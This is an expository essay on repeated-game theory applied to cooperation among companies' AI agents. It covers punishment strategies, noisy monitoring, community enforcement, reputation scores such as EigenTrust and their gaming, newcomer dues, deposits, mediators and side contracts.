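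Price wars therefore break out even when nobody has cheated. In Green and Porter's model, every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They still have to start a price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. In one example with weekly price data, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week, so a ten-week price war occurs about once a year. These figures are close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter argued that price wars may be what keeps a cartel going, whereas observers had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing and that regulators could leave the market alone. It likewise seems sensible not to treat repeated price wars between pricing agents as a sign that their collusion is failing.

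Longer punishments deter defection more strongly but waste more rounds on mutual defection. In the table, each warning is followed by a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection, with the same shared warning sign (a = 10%, b = 50%) and δ = 0.9.

| Rounds of punishment | Does cooperation pay? | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 1.00, because both defect |
| 5 | Yes | 1.73 |
| 10 | Yes | 1.63 |
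| For ever | Yes | 1.53 |

Five rounds is the best length for the punishment here. If it is shorter, the agents defect from the start, and each round beyond five only adds to the losses from false alarms.

Fine-tuning the punishment further adds little to the agents' payoff. Wolitzky shows that if the agents always act alike, their average payoff cannot exceed 2 − a/(b − a), which is 1.75 in this example. This limit does not depend on δ, because more patient agents can punish less often but lose more from each punishment. Better evidence raises the limit, to 1.98 if false alarms fall from 10% to 1%.

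A warning that identifies the culprit also lets the group replace mutual punishment with a fine paid to the victim. Suppose each agent has its own warning sign, which appears with probability 10% if the agent cooperates and 50% if it defects. If the agent pays its partner 2.5 whenever its sign appears, defecting raises its average payment by (50% − 10%) × 2.5 = 1, which cancels the gain from defecting. False alarms still trigger fines, but the two agents' payments to each other even out, so each averages the full cooperative payoff of 2. An agent that refuses to pay faces grim trigger. This threat is enough if δ is at least about 0.71, because the agent's expected gain from staying in the agreement is then at least as large as the fine.

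The argument so far assumes that all agents see the same warnings. *Lecture 8* of Wolitzky's course (2024) uses a two-round example to show how private warnings can undermine punishment. Suppose Alder's agent is sure that Birch's agent will cooperate, then receives a private warning whose errors are independent of what Birch's agent sees. Alder's agent attributes the warning to noise and does nothing. Birch's agent foresees this and defects. This holds however rare the errors are, provided that each agent always has a single best move. Agents can avoid the problem by randomising their moves, or by telling one another what they have seen, if they can trust these reports.

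### Fast interactions and large groups

AI agents might interact every second instead of every week. Shorter rounds bring δ per round close to 1, which favours cooperation, but each round also provides very little evidence about what a partner is doing. Wolitzky presents a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showing that whether cooperation is possible then depends on the kind of evidence. If agents observe occasional breakdowns, which defection makes more frequent, they can sustain some cooperation by punishing after each breakdown. If they instead observe occasional successes, which cooperation makes more frequent, a second without a success is almost no evidence of defection, and agents that all act alike cannot sustain any cooperation once rounds are short enough.

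Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general limit on the gain from defection that a group can deter. This gain grows at most with the square root of the product of δ/(1 − δ) (the expected number of further rounds) and a measure of how detectable the defection is. If a defection becomes a hundred times harder to detect, the agents need about a hundred times as many expected further rounds to keep the limit the same.

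Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show that cooperation in a large group is impossible if the monitoring system provides too little information per member relative to the rate at which members discount the future. This result assumes that noise affects each member independently. A monitor that works for three purchasing agents may therefore fail for 300 unless its capacity grows with the group.

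### When the agents know the last round

The calculations so far have used a constant δ, so another round is always possible. If the companies' contract instead ends after exactly 20 weeks, both agents defect in week 20, because defecting then can't lead to a later loss. In week 19 they know this will happen whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to week 18 and so on back to the first week. With a fixed last round, mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium, even if there are a thousand rounds.

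That conclusion depends on each agent being certain that the other reasons this way, and Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail without that certainty. Suppose Alder's agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its partner is designed to follow grim trigger however few rounds remain. If it defects now, it gets at most 3 in this round and 1 in every later round. If it cooperates, it may get nothing in one round, but it has a 5% chance of getting 2 in every round to the end. It should therefore cooperate while at least 59 rounds remain. In a contract of 1,000 rounds, this small doubt about the partner can sustain cooperation for more than 940 rounds.

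Fudenberg and Maskin also prove that different small doubts can sustain almost any other outcome, so the result does not specifically favour cooperation. In practice, it seems safer not to announce an exact end date. If a company tells its agent when it will be shut down, the agent knows which round is its last, while its partners may not know that a date has been set.

### When the victim would rather forgive

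Grim trigger has another weakness if the agents can talk. Suppose that Birch's agent has defected, and the punishment would leave both agents with 1 a week for ever. Birch's agent proposes that they cancel the punishment and go back to 2 each. Both would gain, so Alder's agent has good reason to accept. But if Birch's agent expected Alder's to accept, the threat never deterred it from defecting. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can renegotiate are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both.

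Their solution for two players is to make the punishment benefit the victim. After Birch's agent defects, it must share its report for a week while Alder's agent withholds its own. Birch gets 0 that week and Alder gets 3, and then they return to 2 each. Alder's agent has no reason to cancel the punishment, because forgiving would give it only 2. Birch's agent gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 the next week, so the threat works if 2δ is at least 1. If Birch's agent refuses to share its report during the penalty week, the penalty starts again, so accepting it is worthwhile under the same condition. The threshold for δ is therefore still 1/2, but the punishment lasts one week instead of forever.

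In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The example above does not depend on that proof, since one can check each step of the example directly.

Some games don't allow such a punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms competing on price, an agreement that maximises joint profit withstands renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profit. A cartel that divides profit very unequally would therefore be hard to sustain, even though the folk theorem permits it.

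### Agents that are reset, replaced or copied

A threat influences an agent only through what the agent expects, so the δ and q that matter are the agent's own estimates. A group with poor detection can therefore deter a member that believes detection is good, while a reliable monitor has no deterrent effect if the members don't know about it. The textbook chapter *Supergames* notes that grim trigger generally relies on players who know the available strategies, can work out the consequences for themselves and their rivals, and know that the others do the same.

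An agent that learns by trial and error has to connect its loss to the action that caused it. If punishment starts five rounds after a defection, any of the agent's actions since then might seem to be the cause. The agent might even mistake the punishment for an unprovoked defection and retaliate. Telling the agent what it is being punished for should help. Some agents may ignore sanctions altogether, and even the possibility that such agents are present can stop others from cooperating. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* shows that in a prisoner's dilemma between anonymous, randomly matched partners, cooperation is impossible if some players might never change their action, under fairly mild assumptions about how many such players there may be.

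Resetting a punisher's memory can weaken deterrence only slightly. Suppose that Alder's agent detects and punishes every defection, but after each round of punishment has a 20% chance of losing its records and cooperating again. The required δ rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, because the first few rounds of punishment provide most of the deterrence. If the agent always forgets after one round, however, no δ below 1 is enough. If the defector's memory is reset instead, its company still bears the loss, but the agent cannot learn from a punishment it does not remember, so its instructions would have to include the threat.

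Replacement matters most if an agent cares only about what happens while it is running. Suppose the group continues each week with probability 0.95, but Birch has a 50% chance of replacing its agent each week. Such an agent has an effective δ of 0.475, just too low for grim trigger to deter it. An agent that pursues Birch's interests has a δ of 0.95, because Birch will still be there to bear the loss. So the other companies may be able to deter an agent more easily if it is loyal to its own company.

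When an agent has several copies, the other agents can punish only the copy that defected or all of them. Suppose Birch runs copies of its agent in four separate groups, and all four groups stop cooperating when one copy defects. Birch then gains 1 from a single defection but loses 4 a round afterwards, so a δ of 0.2 is enough to prevent it. But Birch could have all four copies defect at once, which gains it 4 and raises the required δ back to 0.5. Joint punishment also means that a false alarm about one copy ends cooperation in every group.

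Copies of one model may also make the same errors at the same time, which would change the earlier estimate for a group of ten. If the members look guilty only when a shared flaw makes all ten look guilty at once, false alarms occur in 1% of rounds instead of 9.6%. The group would last longer on average, but all ten members would be accused in each false alarm.

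## Theory: how a network finds out who defected and whom to trust

When the same two agents meet every week, the victim of a defection can punish the defector. In a large network, the victim may rarely meet the defector again. Suppose a network pairs 100 purchasing agents at random each week to exchange reports, and Birch's agent withholds its report from Alder's. The two will meet only about once every 99 weeks. If only Alder's agent retaliates, the δ needed to deter Birch rises from 0.50 to 0.99. If all the other agents retaliated too, 0.50 would be enough again, but they did not see what Birch's agent did.

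### Contagious punishment

Economists use the term community enforcement for punishment by agents other than the victim. Kandori (1992) proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that it can work even if each agent knows only its own past dealings. Pei (2023) describes the strategy in *Lecture 16* of a game theory course. An agent cooperates until it or its partner defects, then defects against every later partner, so defection spreads like an infection. Alder's agent therefore withholds its report from its next partner, which does the same to the partner after that. The strategy doesn't require agents to recognise one another.

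In the network of 100, the number of defecting agents roughly doubles each week at first. If it grows at its average rate, about half the agents are defecting by the end of the sixth week and nearly all by the end of the ninth. Birch's agent gains from its defection for about seven weeks, because most of the partners it meets are still sharing, and then loses 1 every week. A δ of about 0.89 is enough to deter it. But if it defects anyway, 98 agents not involved in the dispute also end up with 1 a week instead of 2.

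The victim may not want to start passing the punishment on. In the second week, Alder's agent can infer that probably only one other agent is defecting. If it cooperates with its next partner, it gives up 1 now but slows a contagion that will eventually reach it again. Kandori's strategy gives agents a reason to pass the punishment on only if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector, and Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the network grows.

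*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved this by making the punishment milder. At the end of each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all go back to cooperating. This occasional amnesty cuts every contagion short, so Alder's agent gains less by slowing it down. If agents are patient enough, the chance of amnesty can be set low enough to deter the first defection but high enough that victims will retaliate. Ellison also showed that very patient agents can do without the shared random number. They can, for instance, treat the odd and even weeks as two separate games, so a defection in one doesn't affect the other. Adding more games puts the rounds of each further apart, which weakens the punishment much as an amnesty does.

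With amnesties, a small network can cooperate nearly all the time despite rare, independent mistakes. Agents that always defect are harder to deal with, because an agent that has met several of them may conclude after an amnesty that the network is full of defectors and see no point in cooperating. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result about a few bad apples in anonymous networks, described earlier, concerns the same weakness.

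Contagion also relies on the punisher gaining by defecting, as it always does in a prisoner's dilemma. But a buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller, who is probably honest. Pei describes a more elaborate strategy that works in such markets if they are large and the agents are patient. It delays punishment until each buyer expects that many others are already punishing.

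### Ostracism and the silent victim

If agents can recognise one another, they can ostracise a defector, punishing only that agent and continuing to cooperate among themselves. Ostracism depends on victims reporting what happened, but Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that a victim can do better by keeping quiet.

In their model, pairs of agents meet at random times, and outsiders see neither the meeting nor what happens in it. Each partner chooses an effort, a, which lowers its own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose the same effort, each ends up with a. An agent that makes no effort while its partner does gets a + a², a gain of a² from shirking. Suppose that, after discounting, each pair can expect one more meeting. If only the victim punishes, a shirker loses a future payoff of a, so agents will cooperate as long as a² is no more than a,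 and the highest effort they can sustain is 1. If a third agent automatically learned of every defection and punished it too, the loss would double to 2a and agents could sustain an effort of 2.

When news travels only through the agents' own reports, Birch's agent might shirk on Alder's and then reach Cedar's before Alder's does. This possibility lowers the highest effort the agents can sustain from 2 to 1.25. Suppose that all three work at 1.25 and Birch's agent shirks on Alder's, which then meets Cedar's. If Alder's agent reports the defection, both of them stop working with Birch's agent for good. Alder's agent then has only one relationship left to lose, so it and Cedar's agent can sustain an effort of only 1, and it expects 2 in total, half now and half later. Alder's agent does better by concealing the defection. Cedar's agent then still makes an effort of 1.25, and Alder's agent can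 shirk on it and get 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8.

The same calculation rules out any effort above 1, so permanent ostracism achieves no more than each pair could achieve alone. Alder's agent is willing to punish Birch's, but it misbehaves towards Cedar because it no longer has a relationship with Birch to lose.

Forgiveness restores that relationship. If Birch's agent will eventually return, Alder's agent wants to be in good standing when it does, so it has a reason to report honestly and keep working with Cedar's. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism beats permanent ostracism in groups of four or more if the agents are patient enough or the group is large enough. In their construction, each defector returns at its own random time. It would bring no improvement if all defectors returned at once, because a victim that shirked would return together with the agent that cheated it. For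 groups of three, they also construct a more efficient version in which a defector regains good standing by working while its partner shirks.

Records of who met whom can also solve the problem. If Cedar's agent knows that Alder's and Birch's have met, it can treat silence about the meeting as a bad sign. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could send a signed, time-stamped notice to a public register before they deal with each other, which software agents could do easily. The register helps only if the agents can also prove what happened at the meeting, because otherwise the victim and the defector both prefer to say that all went well.

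Another remedy is to arrange deals so that only one side can gain by cheating. If the buyer pays in advance, for example, only the supplier can defect. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that with such deals, the need for honest reports does not limit how much trade a market can sustain.

Even with perfect reports, the group may hesitate to expel anyone. If three agents produce more together than two, expelling Birch's agent also hurts the remaining members. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that this loss makes the threat of expulsion less credible, but show that the threat can still sustain cooperation, even over a fixed number of rounds.

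### Whether a defection was justified

Indirect reciprocity means helping an agent because it has helped others. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) studied a simple form in which an agent's image score rises when it helps someone and falls when it refuses. Agents help only partners with a high enough score. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing a partner's score exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit. In the report-sharing game, sharing costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, so agents would have to know their partners' scores in more than half of their meetings.

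An image score doesn't reflect who the agent refused to help. Suppose Birch's agent withholds its report from Alder's in the first week. In the second week, Birch's agent meets Cedar's, which knows about this and withholds its own report as a punishment. In the third week, Cedar's agent meets the agent of a fourth company, Elm. Elm's agent sees that Cedar's score has fallen and withholds its report too. Cedar saved 1 by punishing Birch but has now lost 2, so it would have done better to share with a known defector.

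An agent that reasons this way becomes a second-order free rider. If every agent does the same, Birch's low score has no consequences, so Birch's agent can keep defecting.

The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched for rules that do this reliably. In their model, an agent's reputation is either good or bad, and a rule updates it based on what the agent did, its current reputation and its partner's. They paired every such rule with every way of acting on reputations, which gave 4,096 combinations. Only eight, known as the "leading eight", sustained a high level of cooperation and could keep out agents that behaved differently.

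| What Cedar's agent does while in good standing | Image score | Reputation under the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with an agent in good standing | Rises | Good |
| Withholds from an agent in good standing | Falls | Bad |
| Withholds from a known defector | Falls | Good |
| Shares with a known defector | Rises | Good under some of the rules, bad under others |

Under the leading eight norms, Cedar's agent can punish Birch's agent without losing its good reputation. A defector can also recover its good reputation by cooperating with an agent in good standing, even though that agent withholds its report.

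These rules need more information. To judge Cedar's refusal, Elm's agent has to know that Cedar's agent refused Birch's, and that Birch's agent had cheated Alder's without a good reason. Whether it had a good reason depends on Alder's reputation at the time. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a record of partners' partners, and of their partners in turn, can both deter defection and make the punishment of defectors credible. However, the language models they tested cooperated slightly less when they had this fuller record.

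The agents also have to agree about who is good. If Elm's agent never heard about Birch's defection, it will regard Cedar's refusal as unjustified and punish Cedar with a refusal of its own. Agents that think well of Cedar will then regard Elm's refusal as unjustified. One missed message can split a network into groups that each consider the other side defectors. A finer scale can help, because a single disagreement then changes an agent's score slightly instead of switching it from good to bad. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes a proof that, under four such rules, finer scores make groups more likely to recover from disagreements and to do so faster. The scale can also be too fine, so an intermediate number of steps works best.

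### The beta score

Trust algorithms for computer networks generally use a numerical scale. The beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online commerce, estimates how likely an agent is to keep its next promise:

trust score = (kept + 1)/(kept + broken + 2).

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts by treating every level of reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities after each promise is kept or broken. The result is a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. A new agent starts at 0.50. Eight kept promises raise its score to 9/10, or 0.90, and one breach then lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82.

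The same breach lowers an agent's score much less after a long record of kept promises. An agent that has kept 98 promises has a score of 0.99, and one breach only lowers it to 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of all earlier promises with each new one. With a factor of 0.9, an agent's record never weighs more than 10 promises, so even an agent that has always kept its word scores at most 0.92. A breach then lowers that score by 0.08, however long the agent has behaved well. Ten more kept promises restore about two thirds of the loss. Forgetting thus keeps established agents careful, but it also lets a patient agent cheat at intervals and wait for its score to recover.

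Ratings can also carry different weights. A client that is partly satisfied can split its rating between kept and broken, and a large contract can count for more than a small one. Most importantly, the system can discount a rating according to the rater's own record. Suppose Alder's agent has seen Cedar's agent keep eight promises, and Cedar's agent reports that Birch's agent has kept eight. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, Alder's agent counts this report as about 3.6 kept promises, which gives Birch's agent a score of 0.82 instead of 0.90. If Alder's agent knew nothing about Cedar's agent, the report would have no weight. However, an agent may keep its promises without rating others honestly, or the reverse.

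### EigenTrust

Discounting requires a score for each rater, and that score depends on other ratings. EigenTrust handles this by solving for all the scores at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake files, and described it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*.

Each agent starts by counting its good dealings with every other agent and subtracting the bad ones. It sets any negative result to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that it has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. Write c_ij for the share that agent i gives to agent j, and t_i for agent i's trust score. The algorithm then updates every score repeatedly by the rule

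new t_j = (1 − a) × (t_1 c_1j + t_2 c_2j + … + t_n c_nj) + a × p_j

until the scores stop changing. The sum in brackets weights each rating by the rater's own score. The last term gives a fixed share, a, to a few agents that the network's designers trust from the start, with p_j as agent j's part of it. Without that term, the scores form an eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, which is where the name comes from. One can also picture an inspector that walks from agent to agent, following each one's recommendations, and now and then returns to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the share of time the inspector spends with it.

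Suppose Alder's and Cedar's agents give all their trust to each other, and Birch's and Elm's do the same. If no agents are pre-trusted and all four start with equal scores, each keeps a score of 0.25. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a pair are honest partners or cheats that praise each other.

Now suppose Alder's agent is pre-trusted, with a = 0.2, and starts with all the trust. After one update it has 0.20 and Cedar's has 0.80. After two they have 0.84 and 0.16, and the swings shrink until the scores settle at 0.56 and 0.44. Birch's and Elm's agents get nothing, however highly they rate each other, because Alder's and Cedar's agents pass trust only to each other.

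That changes if Birch's agent does some honest work for Alder's and earns a quarter of its trust.

| | Alder | Cedar | Birch | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alder pre-trusted | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder pre-trusted, but gives Birch a quarter of its trust | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

In the last row, Birch's and Elm's agents together hold 38% of all trust. Alder's agent passes them only about 8% in each update, but they pass it back and forth, which multiplies it by 1/a, or five. Elm's agent scores not far below Cedar's, although it has never done anything for an honest agent.

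Kamvar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When 40% of the users were malicious and praised only one another, about 87% of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Half of that 10% matches the rate of honest mistakes they had built into the simulation. When the malicious users served genuine files half of the time, the share of fakes rose to 28%. Malicious users needed fewer genuine uploads if some served only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to others that served only fakes. Together they could spread 5,000 fakes with about 400 genuine uploads, whereas users that each served both kinds of file needed more than 1,000. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise report that EigenTrust does poorly against two kinds of malicious user working together.

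An agent that stored its own score could change it, so several other agents compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a coalition with more than 40% of the network could corrupt this vote. The choice of pre-trusted agents matters even more, because trust flows freely to any coalition that includes one.

### From score to penalty

A low score is a penalty only if other agents act on it. Suppose a client gains 2 if an agent keeps its promise and loses 6 if it doesn't. If the client treats the beta score as the probability that the agent will keep its promise, it expects to gain 8 times the score minus 6. The client can make up for a lower score by demanding a discount, or a deposit that it keeps if the agent breaks its promise.

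| Agent's record | Trust score | Client's expected gain | Discount that restores 1.20 | Deposit that restores 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kept | 0.90 | 1.20 | None | None |
| 8 kept, 1 broken | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 8 kept, 2 broken | 0.75 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.8 |

After one breach, the agent can still find work, but on worse terms. After two, a client has no reason to deal with it at the normal price, and below 0.75 the client should refuse. A client unwilling to lose 6 can also offer a task a tenth the size, which limits its loss to 0.6 and still gives the agent a chance to improve its record. Expulsion is the harshest response because it ends the agent's dealings with every member at once. It also requires someone to control admission, whereas each client can refuse or demand a discount on its own.

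Such penalties could also enforce the purchasing agents' price cap. They determine how hard it is for a defector to return, too. To get from 0.82 back to 0.90, the agent has to keep nine more promises. If clients demand the discount at each step, it loses about 2.7 compared with an agent that stays at 0.90. That loss may be too lenient a penalty when a breach can bring in 50, and it may be too harsh if the breach was a false alarm. If a group never lets anyone return, an expelled agent has nothing left to lose and a strong incentive to come back under another name.

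### Gaming the score

The easiest way to exploit a trust score is to build it up on small tasks and then cheat on a large one. An agent that has kept 98 promises worth 1 each has a beta score of 0.99. If it then breaks a promise worth 100, its score falls only to 0.98. Weighting each promise by its value would lower the score to 0.50, but only after the client has lost its money. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men nearly sold a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other.

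Limiting the size of the next task seems safer than relying on an agent's score to fall after it defects. An agent that would lose 5 in future business by defecting can be trusted with a task where defecting would gain it 4, but not with one where it would gain 50, however good its record. The limit should depend on what the agent still stands to lose, which may be close to nothing if its owner is about to shut it down.

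Rare cheating can also escape notice. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not protect against a user that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and genuine files otherwise. The user's score stays high because 99% of its files are genuine, so an average is the wrong measure when a single breach can do great harm.

False accusations benefit the accuser if the victim is a competitor. Eight invented complaints lower a beta score from 0.90 to 0.50, and some of the victim's clients may then turn to the accuser. Weighting complaints by the accuser's own record helps, as does requiring evidence. EigenTrust avoids most of the problem by setting negative ratings to zero, so an accuser can withdraw its own trust from the victim but can't cancel the trust that others give. But this also means that an agent rates a partner that cheated it the same as a stranger. Fear of retaliation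 can also stop agents from making honest complaints. In eBay's early years, its founder had to urge users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because users feared getting one in return.

Sybil identities are several identities that one party controls. If ratings count equally, a company can create 100 agents and have them all praise the one it wants to promote. EigenTrust blocks this as long as no trusted agent vouches for any of them. However, it also directs 10% of downloads to users with a score of zero so that newcomers can build a record. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of identities and replace each one after it sends a single fake file. If there are ten honest newcomers and the attacker adds 990 identities, each honest newcomer's share of those downloads falls from a tenth to a thousandth, so the attack also prevents honest newcomers from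 earning trust.

Kamvar and colleagues propose making each new identity hard to create, for instance by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. Such puzzles are unlikely to stop current AI agents, so a different obstacle would be needed.

### Why newcomers have to pay

A defector needs only one new identity to escape its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem in a network where everyone can see the full history of every name. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the report-sharing game, each reduced by 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the agents.

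If agents must keep their names, the others can deter defection by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who defected in the previous round. If agents can change names for free, one can defect under a new name every round and get a payoff of 3 each time, while honest agents get at most 2. The public history doesn't help, because the defector never appears in it under the same name twice.

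To prevent this, a new name has to be worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates, and the established agent defects with some probability, x. In a large network, the smallest x that works follows from comparing the two sides of the temptation:

- An agent that defects gains 1 now.
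- In the next round, if it is still in the network, it is a newcomer again. It then expects to lose 2 × x × (1 − α) to established agents, and it misses the α × x that it would have gained from newcomers.

The two losses add up to x(2 − α), and the agent stays in the network with probability 1 − α. An agent therefore gains nothing by defecting if (1 − α) × x × (2 − α) is at least 1. If a tenth of the agents leave each round, x has to be at least 0.58. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 on average in its first round, although it has done nothing wrong. It later recovers part of this at the expense of other newcomers, so each agent's net loss is about 0.53 over an average stay of ten rounds.

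If agents never made mistakes, a network could punish newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. The threat alone would prevent defection, so no newcomer would be punished. But in a network of 1,000 agents that each make a mistake 1% of the time, about ten agents defect by accident every round, so newcomers would nearly always be punished. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large network with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than charging dues to all newcomers. Starting newcomers on small tasks is less efficient than letting established agents profit from the newcomers, because nobody gets the value of the larger tasks.

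A fee for each new name avoids this waste, since money that one agent pays can go to another. But fees work less well when agents differ in wealth. If a fee of 1 deters a small company, deterring a large one to which money matters a hundredth as much may take a fee of 100, which would keep the small company out. Returning the fees to all members only partly solves this, because agents that stay briefly don't get their money back.

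Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each participant can obtain only once per network. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a certificate without seeing the name on it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so the signature appears on the letter. Participants can then use a name that nobody can connect to them, but they cannot get a second one. Participants without a certificate can still take part, but others defect against them, so everyone has a reason to use one. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes.

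For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the company, because one certificate per agent would hardly restrict a company that can create agents at will. All of Birch's agents would then share one record, so a defection by one would count against all of them. Birch could still register subsidiaries and obtain a certificate for each, so a clean record would cost about as much as setting up a new company.

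## Theory: commitments that bind before anyone can defect

Grim trigger, ostracism and low trust scores take effect after an agent has defected, so they deter it only if it has enough future business to lose. They cannot stop Birch's agent from defecting in the last week of a contract whose end date it knows, or just before Birch shuts it down. A commitment device is in place before the agents exchange anything. It either removes the option to defect or adds a penalty that makes defection immediately unprofitable. In theory, this lets two strangers cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they will never repeat.

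### Deposits

Suppose Alder and Birch each hand an amount D to a third party before the week's exchange. The third party returns it unless it finds that the agent withheld its report. Birch's agent gains g by defecting and loses the deposit with probability q, the detection rate, so the deposit deters it if

q × D ≥ g.

In the report-sharing game, g is 1. If the third party catches only a quarter of defections, D has to be at least 4. If Birch's agent finds a supplier that is worth 10 to hide, g rises to 10, and D has to be at least 40 at the same detection rate.

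This condition does not depend on the continuation probability δ, so a deposit works even in a known last round. It therefore also stops the backward reasoning that made agents with a 20-week contract defect from the first week. Changing names does not help a defector either, because it must pay a new deposit before anyone deals with it again. An agent that loses its deposit must replace it, or it will have nothing at stake.

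Honest members also lose ε × D a week on average, where ε is the false alarm rate. With a rate of 5% and a deposit of 4, that is 0.2. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because defecting now raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. The deposit therefore has to rise to 5, which raises the average loss to 0.25. Joining is still worthwhile, since each agent gains 1 more per week from cooperation than from mutual defection. At a false alarm rate of 12.5%, the deposit would have to be 8 and honest members would lose 1 a week, which is all they gain from cooperating. Companies that are short of cash may stay out at much lower false alarm rates, even if they expect to get their deposit back.

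The third party could give each lost deposit to the other agent, so that honest members' losses even out over time. But each agent would then profit from accusing the other falsely.

A deposit also has to match the largest gain from defection, which may be hard to foresee. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) found in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that most real systems let agents act and then penalised any defection that monitoring revealed, because preventing it was too complex and costly. They warn that this approach works poorly when a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest, and cite incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss.

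### Mediators

A mediator is a trusted procedure that chooses a move for any agent that asks it to. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators that agents can choose not to use. Suppose a mediator for Alder and Birch follows a published rule. If both agents delegate their move, it shares both reports. If only one delegates, it withholds that agent's report.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects | Birch delegates |
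|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns Alder less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if Birch also delegates. The same holds for Birch, so each can delegate without risk. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because an agent whose counterpart defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, but neither agent has a reason to prefer it. The mediator only needs to know who delegated and does not have to detect defection, because an agent that has handed over its move can no longer defect.

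Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in every symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to it.

Whether agents delegate to a mediator can depend on what it does when only some of them delegate. Suppose that in the earlier public goods game, where three agents share double what they contribute, Alder and Birch delegate but Cedar does not. A mediator that maximises its two clients' payoff will contribute for both, because each then gets 1⅓ instead of 1. Cedar keeps its own unit and gets 2⅓, more than the 2 it would get by joining, so it stays out. If the mediator instead contributes only when all three delegate, Cedar gets only 1 by staying out and has a reason to join. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, encountered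 this problem when training mediators by trial and error. Agents often refused to delegate to a mediator that only maximised its clients' total payoff. Making the mediator take the agents' incentives into account remedied this.

Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on agreements that withstand several agents leaving together. A mediator helps because its rule can specify a different response to each group that might leave. But it can respond only with moves that the remaining members could make themselves. In the scarce-supplier example, two agents that leave together earn 2.5 each instead of 2. A mediator acting for the third agent could prevent this only if that agent had a move that would hold at least one of them to 2 or less.

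### Contracts and side payments

Agents can also change the payoffs by promising each other money. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) analyses games in which each player, before the game starts, makes a binding promise to pay others depending on what everyone does. It finds that players may still not reach an efficient outcome, even if they know all the payoffs and promises cost nothing to make.

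A small change to the report-sharing game shows why. Let the payoff from defecting against a cooperator be 3.5 instead of 3. If each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting, and both get 2. But suppose Alder expects Birch to make this promise and makes a different one itself: "If I cooperate, I will return your 1.5. If I defect and you cooperate, I will pay you 1.1." Alder now does better by defecting whatever Birch does. Birch can foresee this, so it cooperates and gets 1.1 rather than the 1 it would get by defecting. Alder gets 2.4 instead of 2, but their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.5.

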